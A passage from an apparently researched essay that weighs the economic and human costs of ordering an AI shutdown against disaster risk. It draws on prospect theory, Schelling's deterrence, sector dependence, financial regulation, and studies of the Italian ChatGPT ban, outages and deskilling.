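The $16.7 trillion estimate covers lost output but not deaths from the famine. One way to include deaths is to compare the shutdown and the disaster by the number of lives lost. If a shutdown would kill 10,000 people because hospitals and emergency services work less well without AI, but would halve the risk of a disaster that would kill 10 million, the threshold is a 0.2% risk of disaster without the shutdown, above which the shutdown would be expected to prevent more deaths than it causes.

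Many people would reject that calculation because an official's order would cause the 10,000 deaths, while the 10 million deaths might never happen. Moral philosophers disagree about whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, but most legal systems treat it as worse, and an official signing the order would feel the difference. If the official gave ten times as much weight to deaths the shutdown caused, the threshold would rise to 2%. That weighting could rule out many shutdowns aimed at remote dangers, but not one aimed at a danger of 5%. Exempting hospitals would save some of the 10,000, but would also reduce e if the dangerous model kept running there.

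### Why people may not follow the arithmetic

The formula describes what people should do if they want the best result on average. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people's actual choices depart from it in regular ways. Under their account, prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from where they stand now. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) describes loss aversion, the finding that "losses loom larger than gains".

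An official might see the services lost in a shutdown as a loss and the extra safety as a gain. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, the $1 trillion shutdown feels like a $2 trillion one, and its threshold rises from 20% to 40%. But the official might also see the disaster as a loss. Loss aversion would then apply to both sides and give no special reason to leave the AI on.

Tversky and Kahneman report that people tend to take risks when they must choose between a sure loss and a substantial probability of a larger one. A shutdown decision is this kind of choice, between a certain cost today and a possible disaster, so people would tend to keep the AI running and hope the disaster doesn't happen.

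The evidence for prospect theory as a whole is strong. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) repeated the 1979 experiments with 4,098 people in 19 countries and got the original result for 94% of the questions, though some effects were weaker. The evidence that people gamble to avoid losses is more mixed. In a replication reported in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, 84% of people were risk-averse when choosing between gains and 56% when choosing between losses, so a majority still preferred the sure loss. In *Divergence and Convergence of Risky Decision Making Across Prospective Gains and Losses*, people facing losses were on average neutral about risk or only weakly drawn to it, which is close to what the formula recommends.

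The tendency also depends on how likely the disaster seems. Prospect theory predicts that people will give too much weight to small probabilities, which helps to explain why they buy insurance. An official who thought the danger was 1% might therefore be too willing to stop the AI, and one who thought it was 40% might be too reluctant. Roulston and Smith, however, cite insurance research from the 1970s that found people unwilling to protect themselves against unlikely catastrophes. All of this evidence comes from individuals choosing for themselves, usually over modest sums, so a cabinet in an emergency may behave differently.

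Delay probably matters more. If an official discounts future harm by 5% a year, a disaster ten years away counts for 61% of its full size, which raises a threshold of 20% to 33%. For an official who ignored everything after the next election, the threshold would be 80% if only a quarter of the danger fell before then.

### Deterrence without a threat

Military deterrence usually involves a threat. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling (1980)), the economist Thomas Schelling says that one side makes a threat when it declares that, if the other misbehaves, it will do something it would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. His example is a man who threatens to blow up himself and his companion unless the companion closes the window. The companion can ignore him unless the man has somehow left himself no choice. A threat works only if the other side believes it, which is why an army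 might burn the bridge behind it to show that it can't retreat.

Dependence can deter a shutdown even if nobody believes that anyone would retaliate. If a hospital switches off the AI that reads its scans, the scans pile up without anyone deciding to punish the hospital. Nye describes a similar effect, "entanglement", in which an attack would hurt the attacker even if nobody retaliated. In 2009, for example, the Chinese army wanted its government to sell some of its dollars in retaliation for American arms sales to Taiwan. The central bank objected that China would lose heavily, and the government took the bank's advice.

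Officials therefore don't have to judge whether a threat is a bluff, only how large the harm would be, and they can still get that wrong. Nye cites an example from the political scientist Robert Jervis: the British once believed that German attacks would destroy London as soon as a world war began, and this mistaken fear helped to deter them. An exaggerated estimate of C could keep a dangerous model running just as effectively as an accurate estimate. Leaders can also underestimate the harm. Most European leaders in 1914 expected a short, cheap war, and close trading ties did not deter them.

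Officials can't negotiate with a backlog of hospital scans, but they also don't have to plan for it to adapt, as an enemy might by developing a new weapon to get past a new defense. If a hospital buys a backup model, shutting down the first one becomes less disruptive.

This changes if somebody created the dependence on purpose. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* explains how Gandhi's followers could stop trains by lying on the tracks, because only the driver could then prevent bloodshed. A company that built its model into hospital wards to discourage regulators would put those regulators in the driver's position, with patients at risk. They would have what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid the harm, and would probably get the blame for it.

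A regulator that tells a provider to fix its model or lose it is making the kind of threat Schelling described, because carrying it out would also hurt the country. The more the country depends on the model, the less reason the provider has to believe the threat, and it may skip an expensive safety fix because it expects the regulator to back down. Dependence could therefore weaken regulation long before anyone seriously considered a shutdown. A law that triggered the shutdown automatically would make the threat more believable, but it would also force a shutdown when the danger was too small to justify one.

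Schelling adds that a threat must come with an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes they won't be shot if they stand still. Similarly, a provider has little reason to fix its model if it expects the model to be shut down anyway.

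## What already runs on AI

The argument's first premise is that AI will run functions society cannot do without. As of late 2026, this is already true if "AI" includes older kinds, such as the machine-learning software that card payments have passed through for more than thirty years. Frontier models have spread very fast, but in most essential services staff still use them for advice, and the services would continue without them.

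Whether a model is in a service's critical path matters most. The critical path is the chain of steps that must finish before the service can deliver anything. When someone taps a card in a shop, the payment waits for a fraud score, so the fraud software is in the critical path. If an investigator at the bank later asks a chatbot to summarize the customer's recent payments, the chatbot only advises, and the investigator could read the records without it.

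Losing a step in the critical path doesn't always stop the service, because programmers can decide beforehand what happens when no answer arrives. If a payment system gets no fraud score within half a second, it might approve anything under $50, which would let through a little extra fraud. It might instead refuse every payment, which would anger customers.

The table gives the typical case in five sectors, though individual firms vary a lot.

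| Sector | Main routine use of AI | If all frontier models stop | If all AI stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Fraud scores from older machine learning | Payments continue, and customer service slows | Payments continue on cruder rules, with more fraud and more wrongly refused cards |
| Logistics | Sales forecasts and warehouse robots | Goods move, and paperwork slows | Most goods move less efficiently, and some automated warehouses stop |
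| Cloud operations | Forecasts of demand and detection of failing machines | Services continue, and engineers take longer to fix faults | The same, with more waste and more missed faults |
| Electricity | Forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine | Power flows as before | Power flows at a higher cost |
| Software development | Frontier models and agents that write and test code | New work slows sharply, and finished programs keep running | The same |

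### Payments and banking

Banks and card networks began scoring payments with neural networks, a type of machine learning, in the early 1990s. These specialized programs would keep running if every provider withdrew its frontier models.

Many payments would go through even without AI fraud checks. Card networks have long used preset rules to approve or refuse payments on behalf of banks whose computers are down. These rules are crude, and thieves would soon learn where the limits were. A shutdown of all AI would therefore do the payment system fairly little harm in an afternoon and much more over a month.

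The best evidence on AI's spread through finance is a survey that the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority run every two years. The share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). It has since reached 86%, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026).

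These percentages are a poor measure of dependence, because a firm with one experimental chatbot counts the same as a firm that uses AI to decide every loan. The kind of AI matters too. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, made up only 17% of the uses that firms reported in 2024. Firms saw the greatest benefits in data analysis, cybersecurity and catching fraud and money laundering, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. Older machine learning can do much of that work.

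Since then many firms have adopted agents. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* story on the latest survey, reported that 80% of firms had AI agents. Only 2% gave their agents a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected to let agents carry out trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades on its own. Only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported.

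A firm can still depend heavily on AI that has little autonomy. For example, an insurer might use a model to read each claim and draft a decision, which a clerk approves with one click. The insurer could truthfully report that a human makes every decision. But if a clerk handles 200 claims a day with the model and 30 without it, a backlog would start the day the insurer lost the model. The 2% figure therefore probably understates how many firms would struggle without their agents, while the 80% figure probably overstates it because it includes agents that do nothing urgent.

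In *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the CCAF, a research center at the University of Cambridge, describes AI as becoming "a central, structural component" of global finance. This description is more accurate about how many firms use AI than about how much authority they have given it.

Finance is also ahead of most of the economy. About 20% of European Union enterprises used any AI in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), which summarizes research published by the European Central Bank (ECB). In the United States, manufacturers use AI less than finance and technology firms do. Most EU firms therefore had no AI of their own to lose in 2025, although they might have been affected if their bank or software supplier had lost its AI.

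### Goods, servers and electricity

Logistics companies use machine learning to predict how much of each product people will buy and where. They often plan delivery routes with mathematical optimization, which need not involve learning from data. They use general-purpose models mostly for work with text, such as answering customers, reading customs forms and drafting messages to carriers. Without the general-purpose models, deliveries would continue, but clerks would have to read more of the forms themselves.

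A shutdown of all AI would be harder on logistics. A supermarket could order stock from last year's sales and accept some empty shelves. A warehouse whose robots recognize objects through cameras might have to stop until people could do the picking, which could take a long time if the building has no aisles for people to walk down. Driverless vehicles would stop altogether because they have no driver to take over.

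AI depends on cloud computing more than cloud computing depends on AI. Ordinary software assigns work to servers, copies data and restarts failed programs. Machine learning predicts demand and spots disks about to fail. Since 2018, Google has also let a machine-learning system adjust the cooling in some of its data centers, and operators can return control to ordinary rules. Language models suggest repairs and help engineers search error records. Without these models, a fault that would have taken twenty minutes to find might take two hours, a delay that would be serious during a large outage but minor otherwise.

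An electricity grid has to match supply to demand from second to second, and it does this with automatic control equipment that long predates modern AI. Operators use machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. If they lost those forecasts, they could go back to older statistical methods and keep more power stations running in reserve, which would use extra fuel. The power would stay on unless the replacement forecasts were very bad or the grid was already short of power.

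The evidence on physical infrastructure is much weaker than that on finance, and a lot of it is opinion. Network World's *AI will likely shut down critical infrastructure on its own* (2026) quotes several consultants who think companies are handing industrial controls to autonomous agents too quickly. The research firm Gartner predicts that AI problems will shut down critical infrastructure in a major country by 2028. Gartner sells advice on technology, and its prediction doesn't show how many power stations or waterworks are controlled by agents today.

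Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, examine how AI becomes part of physical infrastructure in farming, oil and gas, and waste management. They interviewed two people for each industry and make no claim about how common the practices are.

Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, one of the consultants in the Network World story, argues that an AI system becomes part of the control system once it influences a physical process, even indirectly. For example, an engineer might open a valve whenever the software recommends it. The engineer formally makes the decision, but if nobody at the plant still knows when to open the valve, the plant needs the software.

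Gartner proposes a secure "kill-switch" or override mode that only authorized operators can use. Its analyst Wam Voster wants this in case somebody misconfigures the AI. An override is useful only if the plant can run without its AI, so a plant that installed one and practiced using it would also be better prepared for a shutdown ordered from outside.

### Software development

Programmers probably rely on frontier models more than any other large group of workers. The models write and test code, find bugs and, as agents, work through whole tasks while the programmer does something else. No older kind of AI can do this work, and smaller models do it less well.

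Finished software keeps running without the model that wrote it. If a provider withdraws a frontier model that wrote a program for a bank, the bank can still use the program, but it will develop its next one more slowly. A software company could fall badly behind schedule in a month without AI, but its customers might notice only a late update.

Security repairs are the main exception. When someone discovers a flaw that lets criminals into a program, the company has to fix it before they use it, and a delay of a few days can do serious damage. After a shutdown, the criminals might still have their own copies of open-weight models. Also, if AI wrote most of a program and no employee has read it closely, the first serious fault after a shutdown could take a very long time to repair.

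People have also been handing over larger pieces of work. According to EconoTimes, the ECB's researchers cited figures from Anthropic showing that automation accounted for 39% of task-oriented conversations on its Claude website in August 2025, up from 27% that January. The rest were closer to collaboration, with the AI helping a person do the work. The figures cover only Anthropic's own users and include all kinds of tasks, but they suggest that people are increasingly having AI do tasks instead of asking it for advice.

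### How concentrated the suppliers are

A shutdown of one provider's models would do more damage if everybody had bought from that provider. Financial regulators worry about reliance on one provider for a different reason: an accident at one company could hit many banks at once. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published a report on AI in 2024. Altiorem's summary of it, *The financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, lists dependence on outside suppliers among the key risks, along with cyberattacks and markets moving together. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers".

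The Bank of England measures supplier concentration by asking firms to name their suppliers and calculating the share of mentions that go to the top three in each category. In 2024 that share was 73% for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data. In the 2026 survey, three companies held 79% of the reported relationships for cloud services and computing power, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.com.

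Taken at face value, the 2024 figures mean that an average member of the top three supplied about 15% of the models, so withdrawing all of one such company's models would have affected about that share of supply relationships. But the measure gives every relationship equal weight, so a contract for summarizing meetings counts as much as one for approving loans. It may also miss cases where different suppliers build their products on the same frontier model.

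Firms don't always understand the AI they rely on. In the 2026 survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports the same figure. Only 24% of surveyed firms claimed a deep understanding of the outside systems they used, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances about safety.

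In a 2026 reply to members of Parliament, the Bank of England said the AI Consortium, a group of experts from the public and private sectors, is studying concentration among outside model providers. The group is also examining what happens as AI moves into work that matters more for financial stability, such as assessing credit risk.

### Which suppliers regulators treat as critical

The European Union and Britain have laws that let financial regulators oversee technology companies directly if too many banks and insurers depend on them. As of early December 2026, neither had designated a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic for such oversight.

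The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. The EU's three financial authorities collected those registers and then, in November 2025, designated 19 companies as critical third-party technology providers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* adds that it includes data-center operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms.

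Officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to qualify in future, but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The criteria include a supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in essential activities, and whether customers have suitable alternatives. These are close to the first and third premises of the argument about dependence, so the officials seem to expect those premises to become true of at least some AI companies.

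Marc Andries, who helps run DORA oversight, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime. They may simply want clear rules, or to reassure cautious banks. Being described as critical in an official document might also help a company that expected trouble from other regulators.

Britain's regime is newer and covers fewer companies. On July 13, 2026, regulators began overseeing the first four. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists them as the relevant arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Earlier that year, a parliamentary committee had recommended using the law for both AI and cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). Banks know all four companies better for cloud services and databases than for chatbots.

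All four also sell access to frontier models, including those of other companies, so the regime may reach some AI indirectly. But the regime is meant to keep services running. The British regulators oversee only the resilience of the services these companies provide to financial firms, and they expect the companies to manage risks and report major incidents quickly. A company could meet all these duties and still leave its customers without a substitute if a government ordered it to withdraw a model. Under both regimes, the banks remain responsible for having a plan.

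### Wealth that depends on AI

A broad and lasting shutdown of frontier models would make many people poorer even if every service had a perfect fallback, because investors have bet heavily on AI's future profits.

In late 2025, the 20 largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of big American companies, made up 52% of its value, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. AI-related companies dominated the top ten. Large technology companies were each spending between $72 billion and $125 billion a year on AI chips and data centers. Gita Gopinath, former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a stock market crash on the scale of the one in 2000 could destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth and $15 trillion of foreign investors' wealth.

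These figures are a year old, but the concern remains. In November 2026 the ECB warned that share prices still depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI companies, which were also taking on more debt. It added that circular financing made the real demand for AI hard to judge. The Bulletin gives the example of the chipmaker Nvidia, which planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, while OpenAI planned to buy more of Nvidia's chips.

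The 52% overstates what is at stake in a shutdown, because an "AI-related" company can still earn most of its money from other things. Amazon would still deliver parcels, and Microsoft would still sell spreadsheets. The scope of the shutdown matters even more, because if only one provider had to withdraw a model, its shares might fall while its rivals' rose. Length also matters, because a share price reflects many years of profits. If a company is worth 25 years of profits, losing nineteen days of them reduces its value by only about 0.2%. Its shares would fall much further if investors thought the next shutdown would be permanent.

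A fall in share prices also doesn't by itself reduce what a country can produce. If a manufacturer's shares halve in price because investors expect lower profits, it still has the same buildings, machines and workers the next day, whereas a fire that destroyed its factory would leave the country able to make fewer goods. Some of the lost share value may have been based on profits the company was never going to earn.

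Falling asset prices can still reduce output, first by making people spend less. Economists often assume that households cut their yearly spending by a few cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. At three cents, a $20 trillion loss would reduce spending by $600 billion a year. Companies would also stop building data centers, which would put builders and electricians out of work. Deutsche Bank warned in September 2025 that the United States might already have been in recession without the technology industry's spending on AI.

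Debt can make this worse. Shareholders bear their own losses, but a company that can't repay a loan passes its loss on to the lender, which may then stop lending to other borrowers. This is a large part of why the 2008 financial crisis did more damage than the fall in technology shares after 2000. The ECB thinks euro-area banks have little direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets but could suffer through their links with investment funds and other lenders.

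The shutdown threshold depends heavily on whether the cost is measured as lost wealth or lost output. In the earlier example, a disaster would do $10 trillion of harm and a shutdown would halve its probability. If the shutdown cost $20 trillion, the full loss of household wealth, the threshold would be 400%, so the shutdown would not be justified even if the disaster were certain. If it cost $600 billion, one year's lost spending, the threshold would be 12%. The true cost would be higher than $600 billion, since the slump could last for years and investment would also fall. But adding the full drop in share prices to the value of the lost services would count some of the same loss twice, because part of the shares' value came from the profits on those services.

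Politicians may care about the $20 trillion anyway. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 62% of Americans reported owning stocks, and many of them would see their savings shrink within hours of a shutdown announcement. But AI shares could also crash without a shutdown, because profits disappointed. Switching the models off would then destroy less paper wealth, while a hospital that relied on one of them would need it as much as before.

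## What happens when people suddenly lose access to AI

To measure how much firms would lose without AI, researchers need to study people who had it and then lost it. Counting the firms that use AI doesn't measure this. In the few cases so far, a regulator banned a chatbot for a month, AI services broke down for hours at a time, and volunteers gave them up for a few days. None of these losses lasted long, and in most of them people could still use another AI.

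### Italy's ChatGPT ban

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off its Italian users. Access returned four weeks later, after OpenAI had responded to those concerns. The ban was sudden and covered only one country, so researchers could compare Italian programmers with those in similar countries nearby. For example, if output fell 10% in Italy and 4% in France in the same week, a shared cause, such as a holiday, probably explains four percentage points of the Italian drop, and the ban could explain the other six.

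*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked the output of more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It reported that Italian users' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, and then recovered.

The 50% drop applies only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. On an average day about 2.4% of the programmers published one, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points, or about one fewer release a day for every 80 programmers. The drop appeared only among users who listed a company or other organization on their profile, and even their total activity on the site showed no clear change.

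In June 2024 the same economists replaced that paper with a very different one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covers more than 36,000 programmers, adds Spain to the comparison, and measures whether each person did any productive work on a given day instead of counting releases. In this version, the ban had no significant effect overall, except that Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or request) on a given day.

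Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT's wrong answers may have been wasting these users' time, though they admit ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. They judged experience by the age of a person's GitHub account, which is a crude measure.

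The same ban first appeared to halve output and later to have almost no effect, depending on whom the researchers counted and what they counted as output. I would not put much weight on either number. Both versions also cover only a few days, and software projects run for weeks.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period, following 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Productivity was measured by adding up new projects, saved changes to code, and proposals to change other people's code. This total fell by 6.4% in Italy during the ban. Italians averaged about six of these actions a week, so the typical loss was well under one action a week. Novices lost the most, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky had found.

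Bonabi and colleagues also report that programmers took up new programming languages 8.4% less during the ban, and that they reviewed and discussed each other's code 9.6% more once ChatGPT came back. Restored access alone doesn't obviously explain the second result, because the researchers measured the increase against the weeks before the ban, when Italians also had ChatGPT.

These results come from a time when people used AI less heavily. ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began, and programmers mostly copied code back and forth between its chat window and their own files. Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, and the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. Many also seem to have got around the ban, since Italian searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, jumped within days. A programmer who now hands whole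 tasks to an agent would probably lose much more than 6.4%.

Investors seem to have reacted more strongly to the ban than its effect on programmers' output would justify. *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) describes a working paper by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues, which found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI did 8.7% worse during the ban than similar European shares. If a company is worth 25 years of profits, losing a whole month's profits would reduce its value by only about 0.3%. Unless something else hurt these firms at the same time, investors must have feared a much longer ban or more regulation.

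The journal version, published two years later as *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), focuses on stock analysts. During the ban, their forecasts became less accurate, and the gap between the prices at which people would buy and sell shares widened.

### What outages do to stock trading

Outages are a better way to measure AI's effects than comparing people who use it with people who don't, because those two groups differ in other ways. Investors who use ChatGPT, for example, may be younger or trade more anyway. An outage takes ChatGPT away from all its users at once, usually for reasons unrelated to the stock market. If trading drops at 2 p.m. during an outage, and didn't at 2 p.m. on the days before, the outage is probably the cause.

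Researchers can use an outage to measure the effect of losing AI only if nothing else happened at the same time. Some outages start at an internet company that many services share. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare took down ChatGPT and many other services. Other outages happen because too many people are using the AI at once, which might be more likely on a day of big financial news.

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading in American shares fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, the researchers used eight outages between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, and checked news reports to make sure no other service had failed at the same time. Chong puts the fall in trading at roughly 10%, while another account from SMU, the Singapore university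 where all three researchers worked, puts it at about 6%.

Trading fell about half an hour after ChatGPT went down. Traders were probably using it to read and interpret information, because the drop should have come at once if they had been using it to place orders. The drop was larger for companies that had just released news, and larger among professional investors than among private ones.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026), presented at a conference of the Bank of Finland and the European Systemic Risk Board, is a larger study of private investors. It covers 2,340 American stocks and 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024, and compares each five-minute interval with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days. Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during the outages.

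Trading can fall without the economy producing less. If a ChatGPT outage keeps an investor from selling a hundred shares, the company that issued them still makes as many goods that afternoon, and the would-be buyer still has the money. Brokers lose some fees. Any more important loss would come from share prices being slow to reflect the news, which may send money to the wrong companies.

Researchers disagree about whether the outages made prices worse. Cheng and colleagues found signs of less informed trading during outages, and concluded that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also reports that prices took longer to absorb information during outages.

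The study by He points the other way. During ChatGPT outages, shares became cheaper to trade and their prices swung about 9% less. The proposed explanation is that ChatGPT gives many people similar answers, so they overreact together, and when it fails they go back to making different mistakes that partly cancel out.

Studies of ChatGPT alone have another limit, as He acknowledges, because an investor who loses access can switch to a rival chatbot. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a March 2026 paper by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic that handles this better. It covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which together account for nearly 80% of language-model use, from March 2023 to November 2025, and separates severe failures at one provider from simultaneous failures at several. An outage at several providers is the closest ordinary event to a shutdown of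 all frontier models, though it lasts hours and nobody expects it to continue.

### Claude outages and unfinished software

Programmers have often lost access to AI for short periods. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compiles a registry of AI outages from providers' status pages and other reports. From January 2025 to October 2026, it lists 303 disruptions of between one hour and one day to Anthropic's services for developers, including its coding agent, Claude Code, compared with 175 for OpenAI. Anthropic's disruptions were shorter, averaging under three hours while OpenAI's averaged about five, and they added up to 838 hours, or about 5% of the period. Claude was not completely unavailable for all of that time, since a disruption can mean slow or failed requests for only some users.

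Wu used the outages to study traders who run automated programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Ethereum records every trade and every new program added to it, so Wu could see whether an outage stopped people from writing trading software, from trading, or both.

On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, about a third fewer traders than usual released a new trading program. Two days later, the number was again a third below normal, probably because the disruption had also stalled work at an earlier stage. The next day it seems to have risen above normal as people caught up, although that rise could be chance. Over the four days, the total was about 15% below normal.

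Trading programs that were already running kept working during the outages. Trades that exploit price differences between exchanges stayed within about 1% of their usual rate across all the outage hours in the registry. These programs have to act in milliseconds and a language model takes seconds to answer, so nobody had made their trades depend on one.

Liquidations, in which a program repays a struggling borrower's loan in exchange for discounted collateral, don't fit the pattern of the other results. They were lower by half or more during outages. Liquidations depend on sudden price moves and come in bursts, so this may be a coincidence. Wu tested several explanations but did not find a definite answer.

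Ethereum traders are an unusual group, and the blockchain doesn't record who uses which AI. But the pattern is what one would expect of software in general.

Even for new programs, the amount of code programmers write is a misleading measure of how much would be lost without AI. In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Much of the extra code evidently never became a product people wanted.

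If taking AI away simply reversed those gains, coding activity would fall by up to 64% (from 280 units of work to 100), but releases would fall by only 23% (from 130 to 100). An estimate of the cost of a shutdown based on coding activity would be nearly three times as high as one based on releases, and an estimate based on downloads might be lower still.

That calculation assumes programmers can go back to working as they did before AI. Some may have forgotten how, and younger ones may never have learned.

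### Four working days without a language model

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked heavy users in South Korea to give up language models for four consecutive working days. Ten people completed the study: six university students, a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. They wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use AI, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

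The participants kept working, but most of their work became slower and more annoying. They had to think up search terms again, and some were shocked by how long it took to find things. The English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Others lowered their standards. One graduate student, who usually had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor, decided during the study that they didn't have to be perfect.

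They were also reluctant to ask other people for help because they expected to be a burden. When they did ask, some found the answers better than a chatbot's. Several said they understood their work better without AI and felt it was more their own.

The study probably understates how much these people depend on AI. Participants knew it would last only four days, and some put work off until it ended. "I should start with them now that the study is over," one said of her postponed tasks. Another said she would never have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. People with urgent work had a good reason not to volunteer, but they couldn't opt out of a real shutdown.

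A diary study of ten people can't show how common these experiences are, and the researchers recorded feelings and habits, not output. People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers did 246 real tasks, with AI allowed on some and not on others. Afterwards they thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had slowed them down. Coding tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown itself is out of date, but the gap between perceived and measured time is still a good reason to be careful with diaries.

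### Skills lost, and skills gained

Every participant in the Korean study said that AI had held back their skills. The developer among them called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". If this is common, people are becoming less able to take over the work when AI is unavailable.

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks at video from inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four clinics in Poland that introduced this kind of AI in late 2021, comparing only colonoscopies that the doctors did without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

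A drop of six percentage points is large, and inexperience can't explain it because each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random, and Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the clinics introduced AI. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more adenomas even if they hadn't lost any skill.

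Another reason for doubt is that, in the study's later months, even doctors using the AI found adenomas in about 25% of patients, a lower rate than before. Randomized trials have generally found that AI raises detection, so something besides deskilling, such as the workload or a different mix of patients, probably lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

By those figures, if the clinics lost the AI tomorrow, detection would fall from about 25% to about 22%, and doctors would miss an adenoma in about one more patient in every 35. The full fall from 28% to 22% overstates the clinics' dependence, because the drop from 28% to 25% has already happened and switching off the AI wouldn't cause it. With practice the doctors might get back to 28%, but the study ended too soon to show whether they would.

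AI can also leave people better at their jobs. Wu cites research on customer-support workers whose AI assistant suggested replies. After using it for several months, they kept their faster pace even during outages, apparently because they had learned from the suggestions. A support worker who reads each suggestion can reuse the good ones later, but a student who pastes in an answer without understanding it learns much less. A firm that wanted to be able to switch off its AI would therefore do better to have staff read and adapt the AI's work than to have them approve it with one click.

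### What people would have to be paid

Economists can also estimate what AI is worth to people by asking how much money they would want to give it up. In 2025 Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson reported that American users would want an average of $98 to go without generative AI for a month. With about 82 million users, that comes to $97 billion a year. Stanford University's AI Index put the figure at $172 billion by early 2026, and reported that the value to the median user had tripled in a year.

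American consumers value generative AI at $172 billion a year, so losing all of it for nineteen days, as long as Fable 5 was off, would cost them about $9 billion. If that were the only cost, a shutdown that halved the risk of the $10 trillion disaster would be worthwhile once the disaster's probability exceeded about 0.2%. The true shutdown threshold would be higher, because the surveys leave out what businesses would lose, and people in other countries would also lose their AI.

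The surveys may also overstate part of the loss, because they ask each person to give up AI while everyone else keeps it. One of the Korean students said he used to think of using AI as cheating, but now "you're the only one losing out if you don't." A student like that might want a lot of money to go without AI while his classmates kept it, but much less if they all had to stop together. The same goes for a company that uses AI mainly to keep up with its rivals. But a patient whose doctor misses an adenoma without AI is harmed just as much when other doctors have lost it too.

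### From short losses to long ones

People got through these short losses partly by postponing work. The Ethereum traders seem to have released some of their programs a few days late, and the Korean student left her tasks until the study was over. A day's delay does little harm, but over a month deadlines pass and customers leave. Multiplying the cost of a one-day outage by thirty could therefore underestimate the cost of a month-long one.

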